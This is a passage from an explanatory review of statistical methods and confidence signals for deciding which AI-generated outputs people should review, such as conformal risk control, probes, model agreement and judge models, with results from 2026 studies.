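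Jung and colleagues apply this test to a chain of models. A cheap model judges each pair first and passes it to a stronger one if its confidence is below a tested threshold. They required 90% confidence that the chain would meet the agreement target, and it did so in 90.8% of splits. The chain judged 55.7% of the pairs, against 57.7% for GPT-4 with the tuned threshold, so the guarantee reduced coverage only slightly, although the two setups did not use the same models. The test requires new cases to come from the same source as the labelled ones. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another, the target was still met more than 90% of the time.

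The "right answer" for each pair is the annotators' majority vote. Annotators agreed with one another 81.5% of the time on the pairs that the chain declined to judge, compared with 90.2% on the rest. Some of what counts as error in such a task is disagreement among people, which a better threshold can't remove.

### Limits on an average and on a whole dataset

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a weaker guarantee that allows looser thresholds. Their rule picks the loosest threshold at which

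(*nR* + *B*) / (*n* + 1)

is no higher than the limit. Here *R* is the average loss on *n* labelled outputs and *B* is the largest loss one output can cause. In effect, the rule adds one imaginary output with the worst possible result. For a limit of 5% of all outputs released with an error, it tolerates 49 such errors in 1,000 labelled outputs. A test at 95% confidence tolerates 38.

Conformal risk control limits the average error over many repetitions of the calibration, each with fresh labelled data. An organisation that calibrates once may well end up above the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, with a 10% limit on the average share of each growth that the model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits were probably above 10%.

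The rule also requires that no output's loss rise as the threshold gets stricter. Counting each wrong output that the system releases meets this condition. The error rate among accepted outputs doesn't, because a stricter threshold may remove correct outputs and keep wrong ones. Without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit is set. One fix is to replace each output's loss with the highest loss it would have at any stricter threshold. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), this keeps the guarantee but is more cautious, while applying the same correction to the average loss is less cautious but has a guarantee only for very large samples.

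*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method that, with high probability, keeps the share of wrong labels in a whole dataset within a chosen limit. Every item starts with an AI label and an uncertainty score, and experts label a random sample. For each possible uncertainty cut-off, the method uses the sample to calculate an upper bound on the share of the dataset that would be wrong if every AI label below that cut-off were kept. It selects the first cut-off at which the bound exceeds the limit, and experts then label every item at or above it. The guarantee doesn't require the items to resemble any others, because the only randomness is in the sampling. It therefore covers only that dataset, and it assumes the experts' labels are correct.

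With a 5% limit on error, the method spared experts between 14% and 60% of the labelling on five sets of texts and images. Fixed cut-offs were less consistent. Accepting every label with a stated uncertainty below 10% left 10.1% of headlines on global warming mislabelled. On a misinformation task, a 5% cut-off kept the error at 0.1% but saved less than 3% of the work.

A dataset can meet an overall error limit even when its auto-accept tier is very inaccurate. The 14% saving came from labelling news articles by political leaning, a task on which GPT-4o was wrong 37.7% of the time. The reported error was 4.1% of all articles (the 95th percentile over 1,000 runs), all of it in articles that experts did not label. If those articles make up 14% of the dataset, about 30% of their labels are wrong. Better signals help more than a better test here. When Candès and colleagues trained a router to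 choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article, the saving rose to 42% under the same limit.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, extend the method to three tiers, using two thresholds to send each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut costs by 78.5% compared with having people label everything, while the two-tier method with the fast model cut them by 70.9%. The three-tier method's average error was 4.0%, within the 5% limit. The costs are notional because Zeng and colleagues counted each human label as 32,768 tokens of model output, and the totals exclude the labels used to set the thresholds.

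These methods limit different error rates, and a 5% limit on one can be far stricter than the same limit on another. In the invoice example, a threshold of 0.90 releases 15 wrong totals. The table includes Gibbs and colleagues' method, which works on a continuing stream of outputs.

| Method | Rate it limits | Rate in the invoice example | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learn then Test*, *Trust or Escalate* | Errors among accepted outputs | 15 of 750, or 2.0% | High probability |
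| *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, *HyPAC* | Accepted errors among all outputs | 15 of 1,000, or 1.5% | High probability |
| Gibbs and colleagues | Share of the AI's errors that escape review | 15 of 75, or 20% | Average |

### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

A test on labelled data can also fail when the cases are related. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. Many agents attempt the same task and tend to succeed or fail together. In one set of 13 tasks, 520 attempts carried about as much information as 30 independent ones. On another set, the usual test approved a threshold that automated 98% of the judgments under a 20% error limit. When Gan and colleagues drew new samples of whole tasks, the error exceeded that limit in 17.5% of the samples,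 although the test allowed this in only 5%.

Stricter methods that are proven to hold for small samples allowed no automation on any of the seven datasets Gan and colleagues tested. Their own method resamples whole tasks to calculate the bound. It allowed between 30% and 84% of judgments to be automated wherever a usable judge existed, and it failed in at most 1% of simulated trials, but it is an approximation. Invoices are also grouped, since those from one supplier share a layout and can go wrong in the same way. A random audit of this month's invoices is valid for this month, but it is weaker evidence about next month's if the suppliers change.

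Continuous random checks can replace the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which people review every output below a threshold and a small random share of those above it, and the threshold moves with each error they find. Suppose at most 10% of the AI's errors may escape review and people spot-check 5% of the outputs above the threshold. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold sharply, because it stands for about 20 similar errors, most of them unchecked. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 1/170 of that amount.

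The share of errors that escape then settles at 10%, though this may take a long time. This holds even if the AI system changes or the scores are poor, but poor scores mean more review. With those spot checks and a step size of 0.1, the gap between the actual share and the target is at most 30 divided by the expected number of AI errors so far. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point therefore takes 3,000 expected errors, or 100,000 outputs if the AI is wrong 3% of the time. For systems with rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a version that limits accepted errors as a share of all outputs. Both versions assume that the reviewer corrects every error. In the experiment on interview transcripts, the reviewer was a stronger AI model.

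### DelistBench and the positive records

In *DELISTBENCH*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested triage on a task where one type of record is much harder than the rest. A delisting is the removal of a company's shares from a stock exchange. AI models had to say whether a delisting announcement had come out by the end of 2020 and, if so, give its date and reason. Of the 1,200 records, 400 are positive, meaning there was such an announcement. Another 400 concern shares delisted later, and 400 concern shares still listed.

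Yao and colleagues ran five models with and without web search. With search, the share of positive records that the models dated to within a week rose by 34 to 48 percentage points. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, answered the yes-or-no question correctly for 97.3% of all records, but it gave the exact date for only 46% of the positive ones.

For triage, they used 600 records to train a simple statistical model that predicts errors from signals such as stated confidence, number of citations and length of answer. On 300 more records, they found the loosest threshold with at most 5% error among accepted records, and they applied it unchanged to the last 300. A positive record counted as correct only if the decision, exact date and reason were all right. For a negative record, "no" was enough. These are the results with web search:

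| Model | Accepted, of 300 | Error among accepted | Positives accepted, of 95 | Error among accepted positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 177 | 6.8% | 17 | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 197 | 2.5% | 9 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83 | 1.2% | 2 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 218 | 3.7% | 18 | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 106 | 2.8% | 3 | 66.7% |

GPT-5.6 Luna missed the 5% target, and Yao and colleagues state that their rule carries no guarantee. The other four models had observed error rates below 5%, but the samples are small, and the exact 95% bound does not rule out a true error rate above 5% for any of the five.

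The errors among positives are a bigger problem. Across the five models, the percentages correspond to errors in 28 of the 49 accepted positives (57%), compared with one of the 732 accepted negatives. Each model's counts are very small and the same records recur across models, so the individual percentages are rough, but the contrast is clear. The overall error was low because most of the accepted records were easy negatives.

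The tier would look even better in practice, because positives make up a third of the benchmark but might make up only 1% of a bank's full list of securities. If Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted and misjudged positives and negatives at the same rates as in the test, the overall error among accepted records would fall to about 0.09%. Given a large enough sample, the tier would pass an audit for error below 0.1%, even though 44% of its accepted positives would still be wrong.

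### Setting a limit for each group

The overall error rate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by group size. If a group makes up a share *s* of the accepted outputs, an overall limit of *α* allows an error rate of up to *α*/*s* within it. Under a 5% limit, every output in a group that makes up 5% of the accepted outputs could be wrong. A higher confidence level makes it more certain that the overall limit holds, but doesn't lower the error rate allowed within a group.

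Protecting a group requires a separate error limit for that group and enough labelled cases from it. Showing that error is below 1% in each of ten groups takes 2,990 checks with no errors found, compared with 299 for the outputs as a whole. A simple random sample would need about 29,900 checks to include 299 from a group that makes up 1% of the outputs. The organisation should therefore sample each group separately, which it can do only if it can recognise the group before review.

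Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, set a separate error limit for each true cell type, which is unknown until an expert looks at the cell. Their system labels cells in tissue images, where the mix of types can change abruptly from one region of a slide to the next. It lists the plausible types for each cell and accepts a label without review only if it lists at most one. Experts check a random 10% of each batch, and the system uses the results to adjust how readily it lists each type. With a 10% limit, the long-run error stayed below the limit and up to 70% of cells skipped expert review. The separate limits also hold only in the long run, which takes longer to reach for a rare type because few of its cells are checked.

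As a simpler safeguard, Yao and colleagues recommend that people verify every record the AI marks as positive. This adds little work if positives are rare, but it doesn't cover announcements the AI missed, because those records look like ordinary negatives. Gemini 3.6 Flash missed about 7% of announcements. If 1% of records are positive, roughly one record in 1,400 is a missed announcement, and a random audit of the accepted negatives would need about 4,100 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

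## Benchmark tests of the signals that predict errors

A statistical test can keep the error among accepted outputs below a limit, but how many outputs it accepts depends on the signal used to predict errors. Benchmark tests compare how well these signals identify wrong outputs on tasks with known answers.

### Ranking and calibration

A signal ranks well if wrong outputs get lower scores than right ones. Suppose that eight of ten outputs are right, and a signal scores the right ones at 0.99 and the wrong ones at 0.95. The ranking is perfect, but the calibration is poor, because the average score is 0.98 and only 80% of the outputs are right. A threshold of 0.90 would accept both errors, while a threshold of 0.97 would send only those two to review. A second signal that scores all ten outputs at 0.80 is perfectly calibrated but useless for triage, because right and wrong outputs get the same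 score.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first signal has an AUROC of 1, and the second has 0.5, the same as random scores. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between mean score and accuracy across groups of outputs with similar scores, weighted by group size. With all ten outputs in one group, the first signal's calibration error is 0.18 and the second's is zero.

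In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates of its own chances of success were very poorly calibrated but useful for ranking problems. They had the model pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 valid problems, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, these figures are rough.

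Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because an organisation can set its threshold from a sample of checked outputs. Rescaling the scores cannot fix poor ranking because it leaves their order unchanged.

### Signals from the model's own output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. A common confidence score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities. However, it measures how expected the wording was, and a familiar phrase can be false. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), a small model predicted what users would like next and was right 54% of the time.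 Its average confidence was 0.75 when it was right and nearly as high when it was wrong.

To compute a related signal, P(True), the software shows the model its own answer in a new prompt, asks whether the answer is correct, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token.

The software can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but many answers get the same number. *Beveridge* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models gave between 23% and 67% of their answers the same maximum confidence. With a confidence threshold, either all of these answers go to review or none do. The problem is worse with small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

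A model may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activity, in a direction almost at right angles to the one that encodes stated confidence.

### Agreement and judge models

Agreement across repeated answers, which Box uses as its confidence score, costs several times as much as a single answer and fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 graduate students drew 50 answers per question from versions of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in most cases. In those cases, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, only slightly less than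 the 52% for all questions. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the majority answer of a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, had the same content as before on only 35% of questions.

Agreement between different models is stronger evidence only if they make different mistakes. Of the 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10, nearly twice the rate expected by chance. Models extracting data from neuroimaging studies also agree on wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models from six companies on the same questions about financial documents. Four or more models missed 47% of the questions that at least one model missed. A provisional correction of the grading lowered that to 14%, but the errors were still correlated.

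A judge model receives the task and the output, sometimes with the source document, and returns a verdict or a score. Judges can also be wrong with high confidence. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models specialised in making decisions, most of which made 10% to 30% of their errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more. Two GPT-6 models were more overconfident overall.

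### Probes, trained scores and fixed rules

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it produces an answer. Researchers record the activations for answers they have already graded and fit the probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. Running the probe adds almost no computation per answer, but it requires access to the activations, so it works only for models that an organisation runs itself.

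A trained risk score predicts errors from features that accompanied errors in past outputs. Examples are the error predictor in the DelistBench test and Meta's Diff Risk Score, which rates code changes. Any trained signal is less reliable on unfamiliar material. The decision models in *Beveridge*, which were trained to give calibrated confidence, had calibration errors of only 0.01 to 0.03 on most tests. But one of them was overconfident on customer-support requests, which its training had not covered. It gave 98.8% of its answers a confidence above 0.8, at an accuracy of 88.3%.

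Fixed rules flag outputs that break a known constraint, such as an invoice whose items do not add up to its total. They are reliable where they apply, but many errors break no rule. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) checked two datasets that pair English text with logical formulas. In FOLIO, 117 of 275 entries had wrong formulas, and only 29 of those had errors of form, such as unmatched brackets. The other 88 were well formed but did not match the meaning of the English text. In the MALLS sample, only 3 of 42 wrong formulas had errors of form.

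### Whether frontier models' stated confidence is calibrated

Evidence from 2026 shows that frontier models' stated confidence usually gives some indication of whether their answers are correct, but some models are overconfident, others are underconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy varies by task.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Guessing at random and always reporting 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.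 The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it is not a pure test of calibration.

Three of the 2026 studies report average confidence and accuracy for newer models:

| Model | Task | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Settling open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finding facts among irrelevant documents | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Finding facts among irrelevant documents | 93.5% | 88.9% |
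| GPT-6.1 Sol | Computing land change from satellite records | 90% | 94.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computing land change from satellite records | 71% | 94.2% |

The document results come from Sánchez and cover only answers with a confidence of 90 or more. The automatic grader marked some right answers wrong, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller than measured. In the satellite results, from *EarthRecord* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 ranked their answers equally well, with an AUROC of 0.79. However, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 55% of its runs, and Opus 5.5 did so in only 2%, so a threshold of 0.9 would automate over half of GPT-6.1 Sol's work and almost none of Opus 5.5's.

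A useful confidence threshold can be far below 0.90. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote a text. When the model's confidence was 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time. Successive models from one company can err in opposite directions. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 overrated its own programming work by about 20 percentage points on average, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work by more than 10, though the two experiments used different methods to elicit the estimates. Microsoft's advice to recalibrate thresholds after a change of model therefore applies to stated confidence too.

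### Probes on financial questions

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, compared probes with signals that are easier to obtain on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. Three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) each answered about 6,100 questions, 60% to 70% of them correctly. The comparison included P(True) and a trained combination of P(True) with three token-probability scores. Wang kept all questions about the same document together when splitting the data, so no probe was tested on a document used to train it.

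The table shows the share of each model's wrong answers that would reach a reviewer if people could review 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers:

| Model | Share reviewed | P(True) | Combined output signals | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 22% | 22% | 27% |
| | 20% | 37% | 38% | 45% |
| | 30% | 50% | 51% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 21% | 22% | 22% |
| | 20% | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| | 30% | 48% | 51% | 51% |
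| Gemma-2-9B | 10% | 18% | 21% | 26% |
| | 20% | 32% | 38% | 44% |
| | 30% | 44% | 53% | 58% |

Every signal beat random review, which would find 20% of the errors at a 20% budget. The probe beat the other signals for two of the three models and tied with the combination for Llama. But many errors would remain even with the probe. Qwen, for example, got 30% of the questions wrong. If reviewers corrected every error they saw, reviewing 20% of the answers would lower the residual error to about 24% with random selection, 19% with P(True) and 17% with the probe. Reviewing 30% with the probe would leave about 13% of the answers wrong.

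The probe helped most when the model answered consistently. Wang drew eight more answers to each question. When all eight matched the original, the probe's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.77, against 0.55 to 0.62 for the best single output signal. The advantage was largest when the model picked the right figures but did the wrong calculation, or when it got the sign wrong. Part of the probe's performance may come from surface features of the text, since a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.63 in a pilot.

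Probes did not transfer well between FinQA and TAT-QA, two sets of financial questions. Training on one and testing on the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output signals. An organisation would therefore need graded answers to train a probe for every new task. It is also unclear whether the probes' advantage holds for larger models.

### Repeated diagnoses by a medical agent

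In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic agent that a hospital can run on its own computers. The agent questions a simulated patient, orders tests and returns a diagnosis. On 551 cases of seven emergency conditions, taken from real hospital records, the agent was right 90.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues ran each case five times and scored how close in meaning the five diagnoses were. This consistency score predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the token probability of the diagnosis.

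With a consistency threshold of 0.90, the agent kept 49.4% of the cases, and 98.9% of those diagnoses were right. With a token probability threshold of 0.98, it kept only 22.5%, and 97.6% were right. Both auto-accept tiers contained about three errors, but the consistency tier had 272 cases and the token probability tier about 124, so the main advantage of consistency was coverage. Even if the consistency threshold had been fixed in advance, the 95% upper bound on that tier's error rate would be 2.8%.

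The 279 deferred cases contained 49 errors and 230 correct diagnoses. If clinicians corrected all 49 errors, the residual error would be 0.5% of all cases, with about half the review work. But this was a simulation on past records, and no clinician handled the deferred cases. Some of the counted errors were faults in the records. In one case, the agent consistently gave the diagnosis in the radiology report, but the hospital had recorded a different one because its coding system had no code for the correct diagnosis.

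Consistency also tracked accuracy better when information was missing. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the patient's history, accuracy fell to 70.2%, and consistency scores fell sharply with it. Token probability still ranked cases fairly well, but its values changed little. For pneumonia, it rose while accuracy fell, and it stayed above 0.90. A fixed threshold on token probability would have kept accepting many of those cases.

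Results were weaker on harder cases. On 990 cases from published case reports, with a different model, the best threshold kept 32% of the cases at 89.9% accuracy. The effect of a threshold also depended on the software that compared the diagnoses. At a threshold of 0.85, one program kept 74% of the original cases and another kept 63%. Running each case five times used about five times as many tokens as running it once. Ten runs cut the errors in the auto-accept tier from three to one but lowered coverage slightly, to 46.3%.

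### A judge model that orders the review of logic formulas

Brunello and colleagues found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS sample, then tested whether a judge model could direct the correction work. The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, read each sentence and its formula, answered "yes", "no" or "?", and proposed a replacement unless the answer was "yes". Reviewers would start with unreadable responses, then check the "?", "no" and "yes" groups in that order.

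With this order, reaching 90% accuracy required reviewing about 20% of the FOLIO entries and 5% of the MALLS entries. Reviewing the original formulas in random order would require 76% for both. Part of the saving came from the model's replacement formulas. When the model rewrote every formula and the entries were reviewed in random order, reaching 90% required reviewing 61% on FOLIO and 29% on MALLS. Compared with this fairer baseline, the judge still cut the work to a third or less.

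The "yes" group held about half the entries and was more than 97% accurate, so it would be a reasonable tier to accept automatically. But stopping at 90% accuracy leaves one formula in ten wrong. Brunello and colleagues assume that full review would leave none, because their simulated reviewer corrected every error it saw. The two real experts who made the reference answers at first disagreed about whether a formula was right in 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries. The judge's replacements also lowered accuracy by up to 5% on a third dataset, where every formula was already correct.

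### Why confident errors limit triage

Reviewers don't see errors that score above the threshold, so even perfect review leaves them in place. In Wang's test, all eight extra samples matched Qwen's answer 82% of the time, and 23% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If an organisation auto-accepted the unanimous answers and reviewers corrected every error in the rest, 19% of all answers would still be wrong, down from 30% with no review. With Llama, only 5% would still be wrong, but reviewers would have to check 64% of the answers.

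The organisation cannot catch unanimous wrong answers by raising the threshold, because they already have the highest possible score. Wrong answers often have high stated confidence too. Across the six models in Sánchez's document test, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, or about 50% under the corrected grading. More samples can expose some of these errors, as the ten-run medical test shows, but others persist. On 28% of the GPQA questions in Ding's study, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran them.

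Finding errors among the unanimous answers requires a signal with different information, such as a probe or a check against the source. Of the 5% of Qwen's unanimous answers that the probe rated most suspicious, 79% were wrong, but these were only 17% of all the wrong unanimous answers. Reviewing the most suspicious 30% would find 60% of them. Reviewing all the non-unanimous answers as well would mean checking about 43% of Qwen's output, and nearly 8% of the final answers would still be wrong even with perfect reviewers.

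## Simulations of whole tiered workflows

Most benchmark tests measure only how well a signal separates right outputs from wrong ones. A replay study also simulates the rest of the workflow. Researchers take outputs whose correct answers they already know, apply a triage rule, and count how much review the rule would have required and how many errors would have remained. This makes it easy to compare many rules on the same data. But no one reviews the outputs. When the rule sends an output to a person, the researchers usually substitute the correct answer, and they either guess how long the review would take or leave time out.

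### Four models and 91 papers

Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, simulated triage on a routine task in medical research, copying facts from published papers into a table. Four models (Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) each read 91 papers on AI for brain imaging and filled in 22 fields per paper, from the year of publication to the method of validation. Of the resulting 2,002 items, the analysis leaves out eight for which every model answered "not reported". Experts had already agreed on reference answers for these papers.

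Sanlier and colleagues used the number of models that gave the same answer as the quality signal. Their main rule automatically accepted unanimous answers, sent answers shared by three of the four models to a quick check, and sent all others to full review. They set the effort of a full review at 1 and a quick check at 0.2.

| Models agreeing | Review tier | Items | Effort per item | Total effort |
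|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | Auto-accept | 910 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | Quick check | 330 | 0.2 | 66 |
| Fewer | Full review | 754 | 1 | 754 |
| All items | | 1,994 | | 820 |

Full review of everything would take 1,994 units of effort, while the rule takes 820, a saving of 59%. The weight given to a quick check has little effect because only 330 answers get one. The saving is 61% at a weight of 0.1 and 54% at 0.5. Accepting those answers without a quick check would raise the saving only to 62%, and about 90 of them were wrong in meaning.

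Of the unanimous answers, 129 (14.2%) did not exactly match the reference, but only 43 (4.7%) were wrong in meaning. The other mismatches differed only in wording or format. If reviewers corrected every error in the other two tiers, the 43 remaining errors would give a residual error rate of 2.2%.

The researchers had also sorted the fields by difficulty before the analysis. On simple fields, such as the year or the study design, 96.6% of unanimous answers matched the reference exactly. The rate was 73.2% on medium fields, such as the journal or the type of scan, and 38.1% on complex fields, such as the sample size or the model architecture.

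The last figure is 8 out of 21 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 59%. It also adds few mismatches to the auto-accept tier, because the models rarely agreed on complex fields. The medium fields account for 98 of the 129 mismatches, but many of those 98 were probably harmless. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same outputs, found that each model matched the reference on the journal's name in only about a third of papers, yet the models mostly agreed with one another on it. A cautious organisation could auto-accept unanimous answers on simple fields only, which would cover 26% of the items, with 3.4% of those failing an exact match.

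### Errors that models share

When answers were judged by meaning, each of the four models was wrong on 17% to 20% of items. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong together on about 0.1% of items, or two of the 1,994, whether or not their wrong answers matched. They actually gave the same wrong answer on 43 items. Part of the excess arises because some items are harder for every model, but triage still lets these unanimous errors through.

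Sanlier and colleagues argue that the models agreed more with each other than with the reference answers. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.53 to 0.58 between pairs of models, but only 0.40 to 0.50 between each model and the reference. This is weaker evidence than the count of 43, because a difference in format produces the same pattern. If the experts wrote a label one way and all four models wrote it another way, the models would agree with each other and not with the experts. Sanlier and colleagues acknowledge that this happened with the field for the type of AI.

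*From API to Action* (Young, Fonseca and Poston, 2026) reports an error shared by four models from different companies. The models extracted details of 67 registered trials that used weak electrical currents to treat Parkinson's disease. One trial also included deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes. All four models classified it as non-invasive, even though each quoted the sentence that mentioned the implants. It was the only invasive trial in the set, so the models agreed perfectly on this field but failed to identify any invasive trials.

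Larger tests show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading every model in a panel may therefore reduce errors but make a larger share of the remaining ones unanimous.

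*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

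Agreement among models can still be a good sign that an answer is correct on easy tasks. Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, asked eight small open models to decide from 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials whether each trial tested a drug. When at least four of five models had to agree, a typical panel answered for 87% of the abstracts and was right on 97.8% of those. In comparison, two people working separately, with a third to settle disagreements, were right on 96.3%.

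The panel would make about 19 errors among the 883 abstracts it accepted, while double review made 38 errors across all 1,020. The workflow would beat double review if people made fewer than 19 errors on the other 137, which are presumably the hard ones. However, the researchers corrected the reference answers in a way that favours the models. A fourth reviewer rechecked an abstract only if at least four models contradicted the human answer, and could read the models' explanations while doing so. Any mistake shared by the people and the models would have stayed in the reference as a correct answer.

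Software can also count different wording as disagreement, which wastes reviewers' time. When Young and colleagues required identical text, their models agreed on the targeted brain region only 48.6% of the time. When they treated "M1" and "primary motor cortex" as the same answer, agreement on the trials that named a target rose to 93.9%. The neuroimaging rule probably sends some correct answers to full review for this reason. The four models gave four different answers on 345 items, but at least one answer had the right meaning in 96% of these.

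### Learning from the reviewers

Triage can also learn from corrections as they come in. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on cancer records. A line of therapy is a numbered stage in a patient's treatment. Switching drugs because the disease has progressed usually starts a new line, while planned maintenance treatment does not, and the records often don't state the reason for a change. GPT-5-mini decided whether each change of treatment started a new line for 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Clinicians had already classified all 136 cases.

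The model got 56 of 780 changes wrong, but roughly three in ten patients had at least one error and therefore counted as incorrect. The errors clustered in a few situations. For example, changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 9% of all changes but 34% of the errors.

The method scores each patient on how clinicians have ruled in similar cases:

1. The software groups changes of treatment by pattern, such as adding a drug or repeating an earlier combination.
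2. For each type of call within a pattern, it estimates the chance that a clinician would overturn it. The estimate is (*e* + 4*π*)/(*n* + 4), where clinicians have reviewed *n* such calls and overturned *e* of them, and *π* is a starting guess based on how they usually decide that pattern.
3. It multiplies together the chances that each of a patient's calls is right.
4. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores. Their decisions update the estimates and go into the model's prompt as precedents.

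If the starting guess for the error rate is 25%, and clinicians have reviewed eight "same line" calls on repeated treatments and overturned one, the estimated error rate is (1 + 1)/12, or 17%. A patient with three such calls then has a 58% chance of having all three correct. The starting guess counts for less as reviews accumulate.

In the replay, residual error fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed 44.6% of the patients. Reaching the same error rate required reviewing 62.2% of them when they were ordered by the model's stated confidence, and 81.9% when they were reviewed at random. Every strategy added the same kind of precedents to the prompt, so the difference comes from the order of review. Stated confidence did poorly because the model rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10 on 96% of its calls. An ideal ordering that picked only patients with errors would have required reviewing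 29.8%.

These figures are averages over 100 simulated cohorts of 100 patients, and the new method beat stated confidence in every cohort. But all the cohorts came from the same 136 patients, so any two share at least 64, and the result is weak evidence of how the method would do at another hospital or on another disease.

A real team would also not know when residual error had fallen to 5%, since that requires the right answers for the patients nobody has reviewed. It would have to rely on the method's own estimate, which typically fell to 5% only after 56% of patients had been reviewed. By then the actual error was 2.1%. The estimate was cautious, but stopping there would save 44% of the reviews instead of 55%.

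### Disagreement between two readers

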